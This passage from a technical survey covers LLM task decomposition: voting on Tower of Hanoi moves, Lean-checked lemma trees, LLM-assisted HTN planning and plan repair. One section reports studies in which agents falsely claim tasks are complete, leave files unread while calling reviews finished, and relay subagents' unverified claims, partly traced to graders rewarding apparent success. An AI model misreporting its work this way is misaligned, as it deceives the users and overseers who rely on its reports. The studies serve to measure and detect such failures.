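*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi. Twenty disks of different sizes start on one of three pegs. A player may move only the top disk of a peg and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving the whole stack to another peg takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of the moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

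Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, and gave it one move at a time:

1. The harness sends the model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The harness discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. It requests more replies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
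5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the strategy moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place.

If the correct answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, requiring a lead of *k* votes selects the correct answer with probability

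1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 99%, a lead of three votes gives only about a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need only a small lead. GPT-4.1-mini made about one error in 1,000 moves, so a lead of three was enough, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

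The small steps matter because two long sequences of moves rarely match exactly. According to the paper's cost formula, if the model gets each move right 99% of the time, subtasks of 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as single moves.

Errors were not fully independent. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, though they were too rare to affect the average much. When the researchers kept long replies and repaired bad formatting, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. Discarding long or badly formatted replies made these shared errors less common but did not eliminate them. On one step that took 18 votes, the model twice read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. Both replies proposed the same illegal move and counted as different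 answers only because the resulting position was written differently in each.

The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves, so each call only had to apply a rule that a short program can apply without error. The paper presents this as a deliberate choice, to test whether models can execute a strategy separately from whether they can find one. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a model could find such a decomposition itself. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real workflows rarely come with known step boundaries and that repeated sampling is expensive.

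A smaller experiment in the same paper did let the model write the decomposition, for the task of multiplying two large numbers. At each level, the model split a problem into two simpler ones and gave a rule for combining their answers. Because the proposed splits could differ in wording, further model calls voted on which was best. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is still a favourable case, because multiplication has well-known recursive methods.

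### Lemma trees in formal proof

In formal mathematics, a program can check a model's decomposition exactly. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks every inference. A model can split a theorem into lemmas, smaller statements that help prove it, and use the keyword `sorry` as a temporary placeholder for their proofs.

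For example, to prove that *n*² + *n* is always even, a model might treat even and odd numbers separately:

```
lemma even_case (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n*n + n) := sorry
lemma odd_case  (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n)  : Even (n*n + n) := sorry

theorem main (n : ℕ) : Even (n*n + n) := by
  cases Nat.even_or_odd n with
  | inl h => exact even_case n h
  | inr h => exact odd_case n h
```

Lean accepts this outline because the two lemmas together imply the theorem. If the model had left out the odd case, Lean would have rejected the outline before anyone tried to prove a lemma. No equivalent check exists for the plan "find a mug AND put it on the desk", which leaves out washing the mug.

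*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover built around this check. For each statement, a general-purpose language model first tries to write a complete proof, using Lean's error messages to revise it. If this fails, the model writes an outline in ordinary language and translates it into Lean, with `sorry` allowed only in the new lemmas. If Lean accepts the outline, the system adds it to a graph as an AND node and applies the same procedure to each lemma. Statements are OR nodes, since any one valid outline is enough. Branches can share a lemma, so the system needs to prove it only once.

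Kung and colleagues compared LEAP with Hilbert, a 2025 system from Varambally and colleagues that also splits theorems recursively. They tested both on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult undergraduate contest, and on 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. All systems in the table use Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Hilbert also uses a specialised prover.

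| Method | Putnam problems solved | Olympiad, basic | Olympiad, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 128 single attempts | 0 of 12 | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Hilbert | 4 of 12 | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | Not reported | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 12 of 12 | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Some of LEAP's advantage over single attempts comes from Lean's error messages. When the model could revise one proof up to 20 times without splitting the theorem, it solved 36.6% of the basic set. With decomposition but no shared lemmas, LEAP solved 73.3%, though it also had two runs per problem. Numina-Lean-Agent, a more flexible coding agent with a different model, also solved all 12 Putnam problems, so such results don't require an explicit graph.

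Lean can check whether a decomposition is valid, but not whether it is useful. In one run, the model unfolded the definitions in a theorem to create a lemma, then folded them back to create a second lemma identical to the original theorem. Lean accepted both steps, and the system repeated them until its budget ran out. SHOP can get stuck in the same way when `get-to` keeps calling itself. LEAP therefore uses another model call to judge whether the proposed lemmas are easier to prove. Without this reviewer, LEAP failed eight times on a Putnam problem that it had solved within two runs with the reviewer. A mistaken reviewer can only waste effort or discard a good idea, because Lean still has to accept the final proof.

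*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to research mathematics. The system worked on results in theoretical computer science from the collection that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had left 22 of the 121 problems in this field without a full Lean verification. The researchers highlight three that Turing Agent completed, one of which required about a hundred auxiliary claims. On a benchmark of 248 theorems, the system proved about 83% at the first attempt.

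Lean can check a proof exactly only after the theorem has been translated into Lean's language. When Turing Agent translated 143 statements from ordinary mathematical language, Lean accepted nearly all of the translations, but only 57 to 62% had the same meaning as the original. A translation might, for example, change an assumption or the order of "for every" and "there exists". The system therefore has a model review the main theorem before the proof begins, and review intermediate claims only when their meaning seems doubtful. A mistranslated intermediate claim may waste effort, but it can't make the final theorem false, because Lean checks that the parts together prove it.

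Exact checks don't become less reliable as a proof gets longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, produced over months of expert-guided work with Claude. If human referees missed one error per million lines, about 17 errors would remain. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after several independent checkers had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and the communities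 used two tools to confirm that the proof establishes that statement. People therefore had to judge the meaning of one short statement, and programs checked the rest.

### When a model decides that a task is done

For most tasks, no program can determine whether a result is correct, so what happens next often depends on the agent's own report. ADaPT, for example, splits a task only if the executor reports that it failed.

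Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents wrongly report that they have completed a task, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by late-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark checks each task by comparing the final state of a database with the state the task requires. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer that it had completed the request. If agents also said this in every successful task, about one claim in nine was false.

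The corresponding figure for telecom tasks was only 3% of failures. In that domain, the simulated customer can also check the state, for instance by looking at the phone the agent is trying to fix. Advani suggests that independent checks may discourage false reports, but evidence from a single domain can't establish this.

Later models have the same problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of documents or code that fitted within their context windows. The newest included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which now have successors. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of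 the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The researchers designed the tasks to require thoroughness, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring subagents improved the reviews more than the models' reports about them. The share of complete reviews rose, but when a review was still incomplete, the models failed to disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Each extra level of delegation also adds a point where a false report can go unnoticed. Smyth and colleagues cite documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

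Training may partly explain why models give misleading accounts of their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, a 2025 model, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave a misleading account in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

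Web agents can also wrongly treat a success message as proof that a task is complete. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites that researchers had altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in at least 99% of the altered runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status.

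Real programming work shows a similar pattern. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Some of these claims concerned details rather than whether the task was complete, so 37% is not the rate of false claims of completion. But of 339 claims that agents retracted after users disputed them, 69% overstated success.

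A second model can judge the work, but its accuracy varies widely. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the customer-service conversations. Each judge's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the task's exact requirements in its prompt. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data.

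Yang and colleagues obtained much better results with GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. They gave it the work records and a list of common kinds of false claim to look for. It scored 93% on a measure that balances performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than when it received only a general question. But this detector checks whether the records support a report, which is easier than deciding whether the task succeeded. An agent can accurately report that all tests passed when the tests don't cover the fault.

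Even a moderate rate of false reports of success limits how reliable a task tree can be. Suppose each of five subtasks fails 10% of the time, and the agent reports half of those failures as successes. Even if the parent repairs every reported failure, each subtask still has a 5% chance of failing undetected, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 23%.

Agents can also fail to recognize that they have succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, found that one open model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 runs but failed to report it in 201 of them, usually because it kept moving around. In a system like ADaPT, this kind of mistake leads to unnecessary splitting of tasks.

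### Failed parts and wrong splits

A parent task can fail because one of its subtasks failed, or because all its subtasks succeeded but were the wrong ones. If a subtask failed, the agent can retry it or split it further. If the subtasks were wrong, repeating them won't help, so the agent has to change the decomposition.

In formal proof, Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem, but it can accept an outline that relies on a false lemma. In the example above, the model could have proposed the lemma that every number is even. This implies that *n*² + *n* is even, so Lean would accept the outline, but nobody could complete the proof. The error would look like a failure to prove the lemma, even though it was in the decomposition.

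When a lemma remains unproved, the system therefore has to work out why. *Maestro* (2026), in which a coordinator oversees several provers, distinguishes three possible causes: the prover lacks some context, the lemma is false, or the strategy behind it is flawed. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) uses a separate model call to help decide whether to retry the lemma or revise the plan. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) deletes the branch below a lemma if the model judges the lemma unprovable or several attempts to prove it fail, but keeps any lemmas already proved in that branch.

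*ProsaBuddy* (2026), which helps to prove that real-time software meets its deadlines, has each failed subagent explain what was missing. Suppose the main agent has split a lemma into A and B, and a subagent fails to prove B. The main agent can replace B with smaller subgoals C and D and keep the proof of A. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, then confirms that A, C and D together imply the original lemma.

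In ordinary work, every step can appear to succeed while the task as a whole fails. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist in time. It had made the change, but the routine skipped every command because each one came after a comment. The user learned that the fix had failed only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

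An agent can complete every subtask and still fail at the parent task, so checking each subtask more carefully doesn't always help. Suppose an agent's tests pass and it pushes its changes to the server, but the pull request that others will review tracks a different branch. Both subtasks have succeeded, so the agent can find the mistake only by checking that the pull request contains the new code, which is the parent task's condition. Someone must state what the parent task should achieve before the agent can test for it. An HTN task name alone doesn't specify this, so ChatHTN adds verifier tasks after the decompositions that its language model writes.

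## Symbolic planners that use decompositions written by a language model

The main argument for combining language models with symbolic planners is that checking a plan against a formal model of the actions takes far less work than finding the plan or writing the methods that lead to it. A language model can easily propose a decomposition that nobody wrote in advance, and a symbolic planner can reject it if it doesn't work.

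### The LLM-Modulo position

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this argument. They divide planning into two parts. The first is knowledge of the domain, which includes the actions, their preconditions and effects, and standard recipes such as HTN methods. The second is assembling this knowledge into an executable plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. They argue that language models are useful but unreliable sources for the first part and cannot do the second. They think people confuse the two because many plans are never carried out. For example, a model's wedding plan may look complete to a reader who never tries it and so never finds that two of its steps conflict.

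In their tests of models of the time, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans, on average, were executable and reached the goal. Performance fell further when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner. They concluded that the models were probably retrieving plans approximately rather than planning. The models were also poor at checking their own work. In graph colouring, repeated self-criticism gave worse results than a single attempt, because the model failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them.

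The framework they propose is a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. Hard critics test correctness, for example with VAL, a program that checks plans against the action descriptions. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models themselves.
3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it.
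4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The feedback can range from a bare rejection to a list of every fault, and some critics can suggest a replacement for part of the plan. Soundness comes entirely from the hard critics, while completeness depends on whether the model proposes a plan that works. In early tests, up to 15 rounds of feedback raised the success rate to 82% in a blocks domain and 70% in a logistics domain. When names in the blocks domain were disguised, the success rate reached only about 10%. Any plan the loop returned was still correct, but it usually returned no plan.

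People help write the action models that the critics use, once per domain. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the planning loop, because someone who keeps prompting until the plan is right may unknowingly supply the answer.

In a simpler design, the model would translate the problem into a planning language and a planner would solve it. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that an existing planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. Their framework is meant for problems that don't fit into one planning language. For a trip with a budget, a timetable and personal preferences, for instance, it can use a separate critic for each.

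### What current models can do

The claim that language models can't plan is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly generated tasks from eight competition domains, including block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models wrote their plans without tools, and VAL checked every plan. The symbolic planners had 30 minutes per task. The table shows the number of tasks solved:

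| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a common baseline planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's score with random names may come partly from memory. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with normal names. Its results also varied by domain. It solved 44 of 45 tasks in a sandwich-making domain, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 of 45 in the Rovers domain, where LAMA solved 34.

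An external check is useful even when models plan well. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the tasks, and without VAL a user could not be sure which ones. The symbolic planners run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while the models need large clusters of graphics processors.

Better models also make the loop more effective. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98.2% of a set of harder block-stacking problems within seven rounds of working with a verifier.

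### ChatHTN and the missing flight

In LLM-Modulo, the model writes the whole plan. ChatHTN, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues presented in May 2025, uses the model only where the method library fails. Take the delivery from the house to the office, with the methods for `planeTransport` removed from the library:

1. ChatHTN applies its method for `transportPackage`, which gives a truck journey, a flight and another truck journey.
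2. It refines the first truck journey into three actions and applies them to the state. The package is now at airport 1.
3. The next task is `planeTransport`, which has no method. SHOP would report failure here.
4. ChatHTN sends ChatGPT the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the definitions of the actions, and requests a list of steps. A second query has ChatGPT rewrite these steps using only the names of the available actions.
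5. The answer is to load the package onto the plane, fly to airport 2 and unload it. ChatHTN puts these three actions at the front of its task list and adds a verifier task after them.
6. The planner applies the actions, checking the preconditions of each. It then reaches the verifier task, whose precondition is the promised effect of the flight, `at(package, airport2)`. The condition holds, so planning continues with the last truck journey, for which the library has a method.

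A verifier task is a primitive task with no effects. If ChatGPT had left out the unloading, the package would still be on the plane, so the verifier's precondition would be false and the planner would backtrack, as it does after any other failed action.

ChatHTN also adds a verifier after every decomposition from its own library. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues had not expected to need this, because their handwritten methods gave correct plans when used alone. But combining those methods with ChatGPT's decompositions could produce plans that failed to accomplish the task.

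### What the verifier guarantees

ChatHTN's soundness guarantee is stronger than the standard one because each compound task has declared effects that must hold when its subtasks are finished. The faulty method that left the package at airport 1 would therefore fail the check for `transportPackage`.

As with any symbolic check, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the action descriptions and initial state that people supply. The declared effects must also cover everything that matters about the task. In the home cinema example, a decomposition from ChatGPT could skip the installer's tests and still pass if the declared effects include only picture and sound. Each verifier runs only once, so the planner may not detect it if a later task undoes the effect.

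ChatHTN is not complete, partly because SHOP's depth-first search can miss a solution by entering an infinite loop. ChatGPT's decompositions caused loops too, so ChatHTN now records each combination of state and task and abandons a branch if one recurs. ChatHTN also requests only one decomposition when the methods for a task have failed, and it backtracks if that decomposition doesn't work, even if ChatGPT could have produced a better one.

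ChatHTN can also solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, because ChatGPT's answers vary. The researchers therefore allowed up to five runs when they tested it on one problem in each of three domains. They removed either one method or all the methods for a task, and ChatHTN found a plan within five runs in every case. With the main method for `transportPackage` missing, it succeeded only on the fifth run. When they made the problems unsolvable, it never returned a plan. It still queried ChatGPT four times on the unsolvable delivery problem, although no method was missing, because it queries ChatGPT whenever the available methods fail for any reason.

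### Learning a method from each answer

If a problem involves five flights, ChatHTN may have to query the model five times for the same kind of decomposition. The system in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (November 2025) instead turns each accepted answer into a method it can reuse.

Storing the three actions would not be enough, because the next flight may involve another package and another airport. The planner also needs to know when the method applies. It works this out by goal regression, starting with the effect of the task and going backwards through the actions. If *G* is the set of conditions that must hold after an action, the conditions that must hold before it are

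(*G* \ *add*) ∪ *pre*,

where *add* contains the facts that the action adds and *pre* its preconditions. For the flight, leaving out permanent facts such as which places are airports, the result is:

| Point in the plan | Conditions that must hold |
|---|---|
| After unloading | `at(package, airport2)` |
| Before unloading | `at(package, plane)`, `at(plane, airport2)` |
| Before flying | `at(package, plane)`, `at(plane, airport1)` |
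| Before loading | `at(package, airport1)`, `at(plane, airport1)` |

The last row gives the preconditions of the new method. The planner then replaces the specific package, plane and airports with variables, so the method covers any package at an airport where there is also a plane. The planner adds the method to its library only after the verifier has accepted the decomposition.

The experiment used ten random problems in each of two domains and removed one method at a time. The delivery problems had five packages each. With learning, the planner made fewer model calls, which left fewer chances for a wrong answer, and it solved as many problems as without learning, sometimes more.

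Success rates were low when the missing method was for the top-level task. The model then had to write the entire sequence of actions in one answer, and longer sequences are more likely to contain a mistake.

The learned methods also consist only of primitive tasks, so they can't be recursive. In the search-and-rescue domain, a handwritten method rescues one survivor and then repeats the task until none are left. If the model's answer covers a place with two survivors, the planner learns a method for exactly two and has to query the model again for a place with three.

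### Locally valid, globally flawed

The next version of the planner, ChatHTN⁺, lets the language model include compound tasks in its answers, so the planner can start with no methods and learn a hierarchy from the top down. Xu and Muñoz-Avila report that this works in simple domains but often fails in harder ones, because a decomposition that is right for its own task can still be wrong for the rest of the plan.

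Suppose two packages must leave a warehouse. Package 1 can go by van or by lorry, but package 2 fits only in the lorry, and the lorry has fuel for just one trip. The model writes a decomposition that sends package 1 by lorry. The verifier accepts it because every action is executable and package 1 arrives. The mistake has no effect until the planner reaches package 2, perhaps after many other tasks. In the terminology of abstraction, the hierarchy lacks the downward refinement property.

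When the planner reaches the dead end, it can't identify which decision caused it, so it goes back one step at a time and requests other decompositions on the way. If there are four tasks between the mistake and the dead end, and the planner tries two answers for each, it may need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 queries before it returns to the choice of vehicle. The limit in the experiments was also 30 queries. Without earlier training, ChatHTN⁺ exceeded that limit on the medium and large problems in two of the four domains, Factory and Mystery.

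Mystery has the same logic as the ordinary transport domain but uses unrelated words for its tasks and objects. ChatHTN⁺ could solve the transport domain, so the model's decompositions must have depended heavily on familiar names.

To avoid these long searches, Xu and Muñoz-Avila first train the planner on very small problems. Each compound task in a checked plan becomes a separate training problem. The planner works through these from the lowest tasks in the hierarchy to the highest, so when it reaches `transportPackage`, it already has methods for the truck journeys and the flight. Each training problem described a state with between 32 and 54 facts. The planner then reused the methods on test problems with about 300 to 2,000 facts, including sizes that it couldn't solve without training.

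In the two simpler domains, the trained planner used more tokens overall, including training, than the untrained one, because it spent tokens on lessons it didn't need. When an expert chose the exercises, the planner learned every method it needed and made no model calls during the tests. But choosing the exercises takes much of the expertise that the system is meant to replace.

### Models that write only the heuristic

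A language model can also help a planner without writing any decompositions. In Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, people supply the actions and methods, and a language model writes a Python program that estimates how many actions remain. Their planner, PyTrich, never discards an option because of this estimate, so a bad estimate can waste time but can't make an incorrect plan look correct.

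In the Depots domain, trucks and hoists move crates between stacks. The shortest method for putting a crate on a target is the one for a crate that is already there, so an estimate based on the shortest methods is usually far too low. A heuristic written by Claude Opus 4.6 uses the current state instead. It adds four actions for every crate in the way, plus two if the crate to move is already at the right depot, three if it is on a truck and five if it is somewhere else.

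The researchers tested heuristics from several models on 180 problems in seven domains. In the fixed configuration, they chose one model and one search algorithm for each domain, using only its smallest problem. This configuration solved 143 problems. In the same planner, a standard heuristic that uses the lowest-cost decompositions solved 132, and another that counts landmarks solved 130.

Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The fixed configuration could use whichever of the chosen model's programs did best on each problem, but it had to use the same search algorithm throughout. The standard heuristics could use the best of three search algorithms on each problem. The fixed configuration explored about as many options as the cheapest-decomposition heuristic on the problems that both solved, and the additional problems it solved were mostly larger ones.

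The five main models' programs together solved 155 problems, counting a problem as solved if any model's program solved it with any search algorithm. The best version of PANDA solved 153. But nobody could deploy the configuration behind the 155 total, because it requires choosing the model after seeing the results. The two planners also have different strengths. PANDA solved all 20 problems in the Robot domain, where PyTrich solved 11 whichever heuristic it used, but PANDA could not finish preprocessing the three largest Rover problems.

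Many of the programs didn't run. Of 928 candidates, 563 passed the first check of their code and 482 solved at least one problem. In tests on six domains, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no usable program for five. Programs that fail in these ways are easy to detect and discard before the planner is in use.

If the user wants the shortest plan, the heuristic must also be admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, have a model write a proof of this property along with the heuristic, and Lean verifies it. Their system works on classical planning, without task networks. The proof has to establish two things about the heuristic *h*: it is zero at every goal, and no action *a* from state *s* to state *s*′ lowers it by more than the action's cost,

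*h*(*s*) ≤ *cost*(*a*) + *h*(*s*′).

Adding up the second condition along any plan shows that *h* is never more than the plan's total cost.

One of the heuristics, for a lift, counts two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger on board, and one for each other floor where the lift still has to stop. An action can reduce this total by at most one. With such heuristics, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. The proofs rely on assumptions about the tasks, which LeanPlan checks before each search. One check exposed an error in the competition's training data, where a tile was marked as clear although a robot was standing on it.

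### Models that write the whole domain

In the most ambitious option, the model writes all the actions, compound tasks and methods, as well as the problem itself. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2,270 planning problems described in English. For each problem, the model wrote one classical description and one hierarchical description. The paper's software, L2HP, converted the model's answers into planning languages and passed them to a planner. Neither a person nor the model corrected the answers.

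| Stage reached | Classical | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| The software could read the answer | 33.4% | 39.8% |
| The planner accepted the description | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| The planner found a plan | 17.7% | 0.75% |

The last row corresponds to 401 classical descriptions and 17 hierarchical ones. The model followed the answer format about equally well in both cases, but it rarely produced a consistent hierarchy. Producing one was especially hard in this test because the English descriptions explain the available actions and state goals as conditions. The model therefore had to invent the compound tasks and methods, then turn the goals into tasks.

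Even the 17 solvable descriptions may have been wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, a method for moving a block to the table omits the step that unstacks it. The planner accepts the method and finds a plan, but the plan probably doesn't accomplish the task. ChatHTN could catch such a mistake by comparing the result with effects a person had declared. In this case, though, the model writes the whole description, so any check in it might contain the same error.

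These figures are a baseline for first attempts by an older model. Repair seems to help a great deal, at least with classical descriptions. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a description, runs a syntax checker and a planner on it, and uses their reports to correct it, for up to 50 rounds. A separate model compares the resulting plan with the English text, without seeing the formal description. This check can catch errors such as a robot trying to take a ring from underneath another one.

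On 106 problems from four domains, 89.6% of the agent's plans worked in a simulator it had no access to. Models that wrote plans directly reached at most 74.5%, and adaptations of earlier translation methods at most 45.3%. The models and problems differ from those in the L2HP test, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from repair.

Puerta-Merino and colleagues suggest adding a repair loop to their system. With a hierarchy, the planner's error messages would not reveal a missing step like the one above, so the loop would also need independently declared effects for each compound task.

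## Changing the plan while carrying it out

ChatHTN finishes its plan before execution begins. If the road to the airport closes an hour later, the rest of a delivery plan may be useless. Some symbolic systems reduce this risk by leaving most of the tree undecided until they need it.

### Choosing a method at the last moment

In the 1980s, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky at SRI developed the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which researchers later applied to fault handling on the Space Shuttle. Like an HTN planner, PRS uses a library that people write in advance. Each entry gives the goal it serves, the conditions for its use and a series of steps, some of which are goals themselves. In each cycle, PRS updates its information about the world, finds the entries that fit its current goals, picks one and carries out a step. It doesn't choose an entry for a subgoal until it reaches that subgoal.

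PRS became the model for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the goals it might pursue, and intentions are the goals and methods it has committed to. This idea of intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described an intention as a commitment that resists reconsideration. An agent with limited time needs such commitments because it can't reconsider every decision at every step.

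BDI researchers call the library entries plans and call the structure they form a goal-plan tree. Goals are OR nodes and plans are AND nodes, like compound tasks and methods in HTN planning, but the agent works through the tree while acting. If a plan fails, the agent tries another for the same goal, starting from whatever state the failure left. If no plans remain, the plan that contains that goal also fails.

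In the delivery example, a BDI agent chooses a method for the last truck journey only after the plane has landed. If truck 2 has left for the depot by then, the agent picks the method that fetches the truck first. But because it chooses methods so late, the agent may also send the package to the airfield before considering whether a plane is there. Unlike SHOP, the agent can't go back and change its choice of airport, so it needs a method that starts from the airfield.

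### Retrying, repairing and planning afresh

An agent can retry a failed step, which makes sense if the cause was temporary. It can also repair the plan by changing some steps and keeping the others, or discard the remaining steps and make a new plan from the current state.

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues argued in *Plan stability* (2006) that a replacement plan should stay close to the original. They measured distance as the number of actions dropped plus the number added, ignoring order. Saetti and Scala use the same measure in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022). If truck 2 won't start and truck 3 is beside it, the repaired delivery drops three actions and adds three, so its distance from the old plan is 6. Stability matters most when people have already checked the old plan, because they may have to check every change.

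Reusing an old plan often helps in practice, although it is PSPACE-complete and therefore as hard as classical planning in the worst case. Saetti and Scala turn repair into an ordinary planning problem in which keeping an action from the old plan carries no penalty, while adding or dropping an action carries a penalty of 1. The plan with the lowest total penalty is the closest repair. To test this, they changed the starting states of competition problems by applying one, two or five random actions. Of 318 problems, a simple search without a heuristic solved 189 with this encoding and 118 when it planned from scratch. Delfi1, a much stronger planner, solved fewer problems with the encoding (229) than without it (243), probably because the encoding slowed its preprocessing.

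Even replanning from scratch is hard to define with a task hierarchy. Suppose the plane breaks down when the package is at airport 1. A classical planner can start again from the current state with the same goal, but if an HTN planner starts again with `transportPackage(package, house, office)`, the package is no longer at the house. As *HTN Plan Repair Using Unmodified Planning Systems* points out, the definition of an HTN solution also covers the actions already executed, so the planner can't ignore them.

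In *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation*, Höller, Bercher and colleagues build a new planning problem whose solutions must begin with exactly the actions already executed. They add the disturbance as an extra effect of the last executed action. The decomposition methods must be able to produce the whole sequence, including both the executed actions and those still to come.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach, which it calls Rewrite, against SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER. Both of these systems keep the actions already executed and look for a new way to perform the failed task, or a task above it, from the current state. In one test, a satellite instrument loses its calibration just before an observation. The methods always place an observation between two calibrations, so no plan built from them contains two calibrations in a row,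 and Rewrite finds no repair. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER treat the preparation as failed and calibrate again.

A second calibration does no harm. But suppose a method for treating a patient includes exactly one dose of a drug, and a step after the dose fails. Restarting the method would give the patient a second dose, which Rewrite's definition rules out. The definition's strictness is therefore an advantage when the hierarchy is a constraint, but a drawback when it is only advice.

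Rewrite also finds some repairs that the other systems miss, because it can reinterpret earlier actions. Suppose the library has another method that begins with the same truck journey to airport 1 and continues by train. Rewrite can count the finished journey as the start of that method. SHOPFixer would try to apply the method from the current state, where the package is no longer at the house.

In 1,000 runs on planetary rover problems, SHOPFixer failed 35 times, IPyHOPPER 97 times and Rewrite 99 times. IPyHOPPER's failures were mostly timeouts, while Rewrite usually failed because it proved that no repair met its definition. For a manufacturing domain, the researchers first had to add an action that resets an order, because some disturbances would otherwise have left no way to recover. People usually write planning domains with only normal execution in mind, and a repair algorithm can't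 supply the missing recovery actions.

### When the author of the tree revises it

All these systems build the revised tree from methods that people have written. A language model that revises its own tree is not limited to such methods and can redefine a subtask, drop it, or change what counts as finished.

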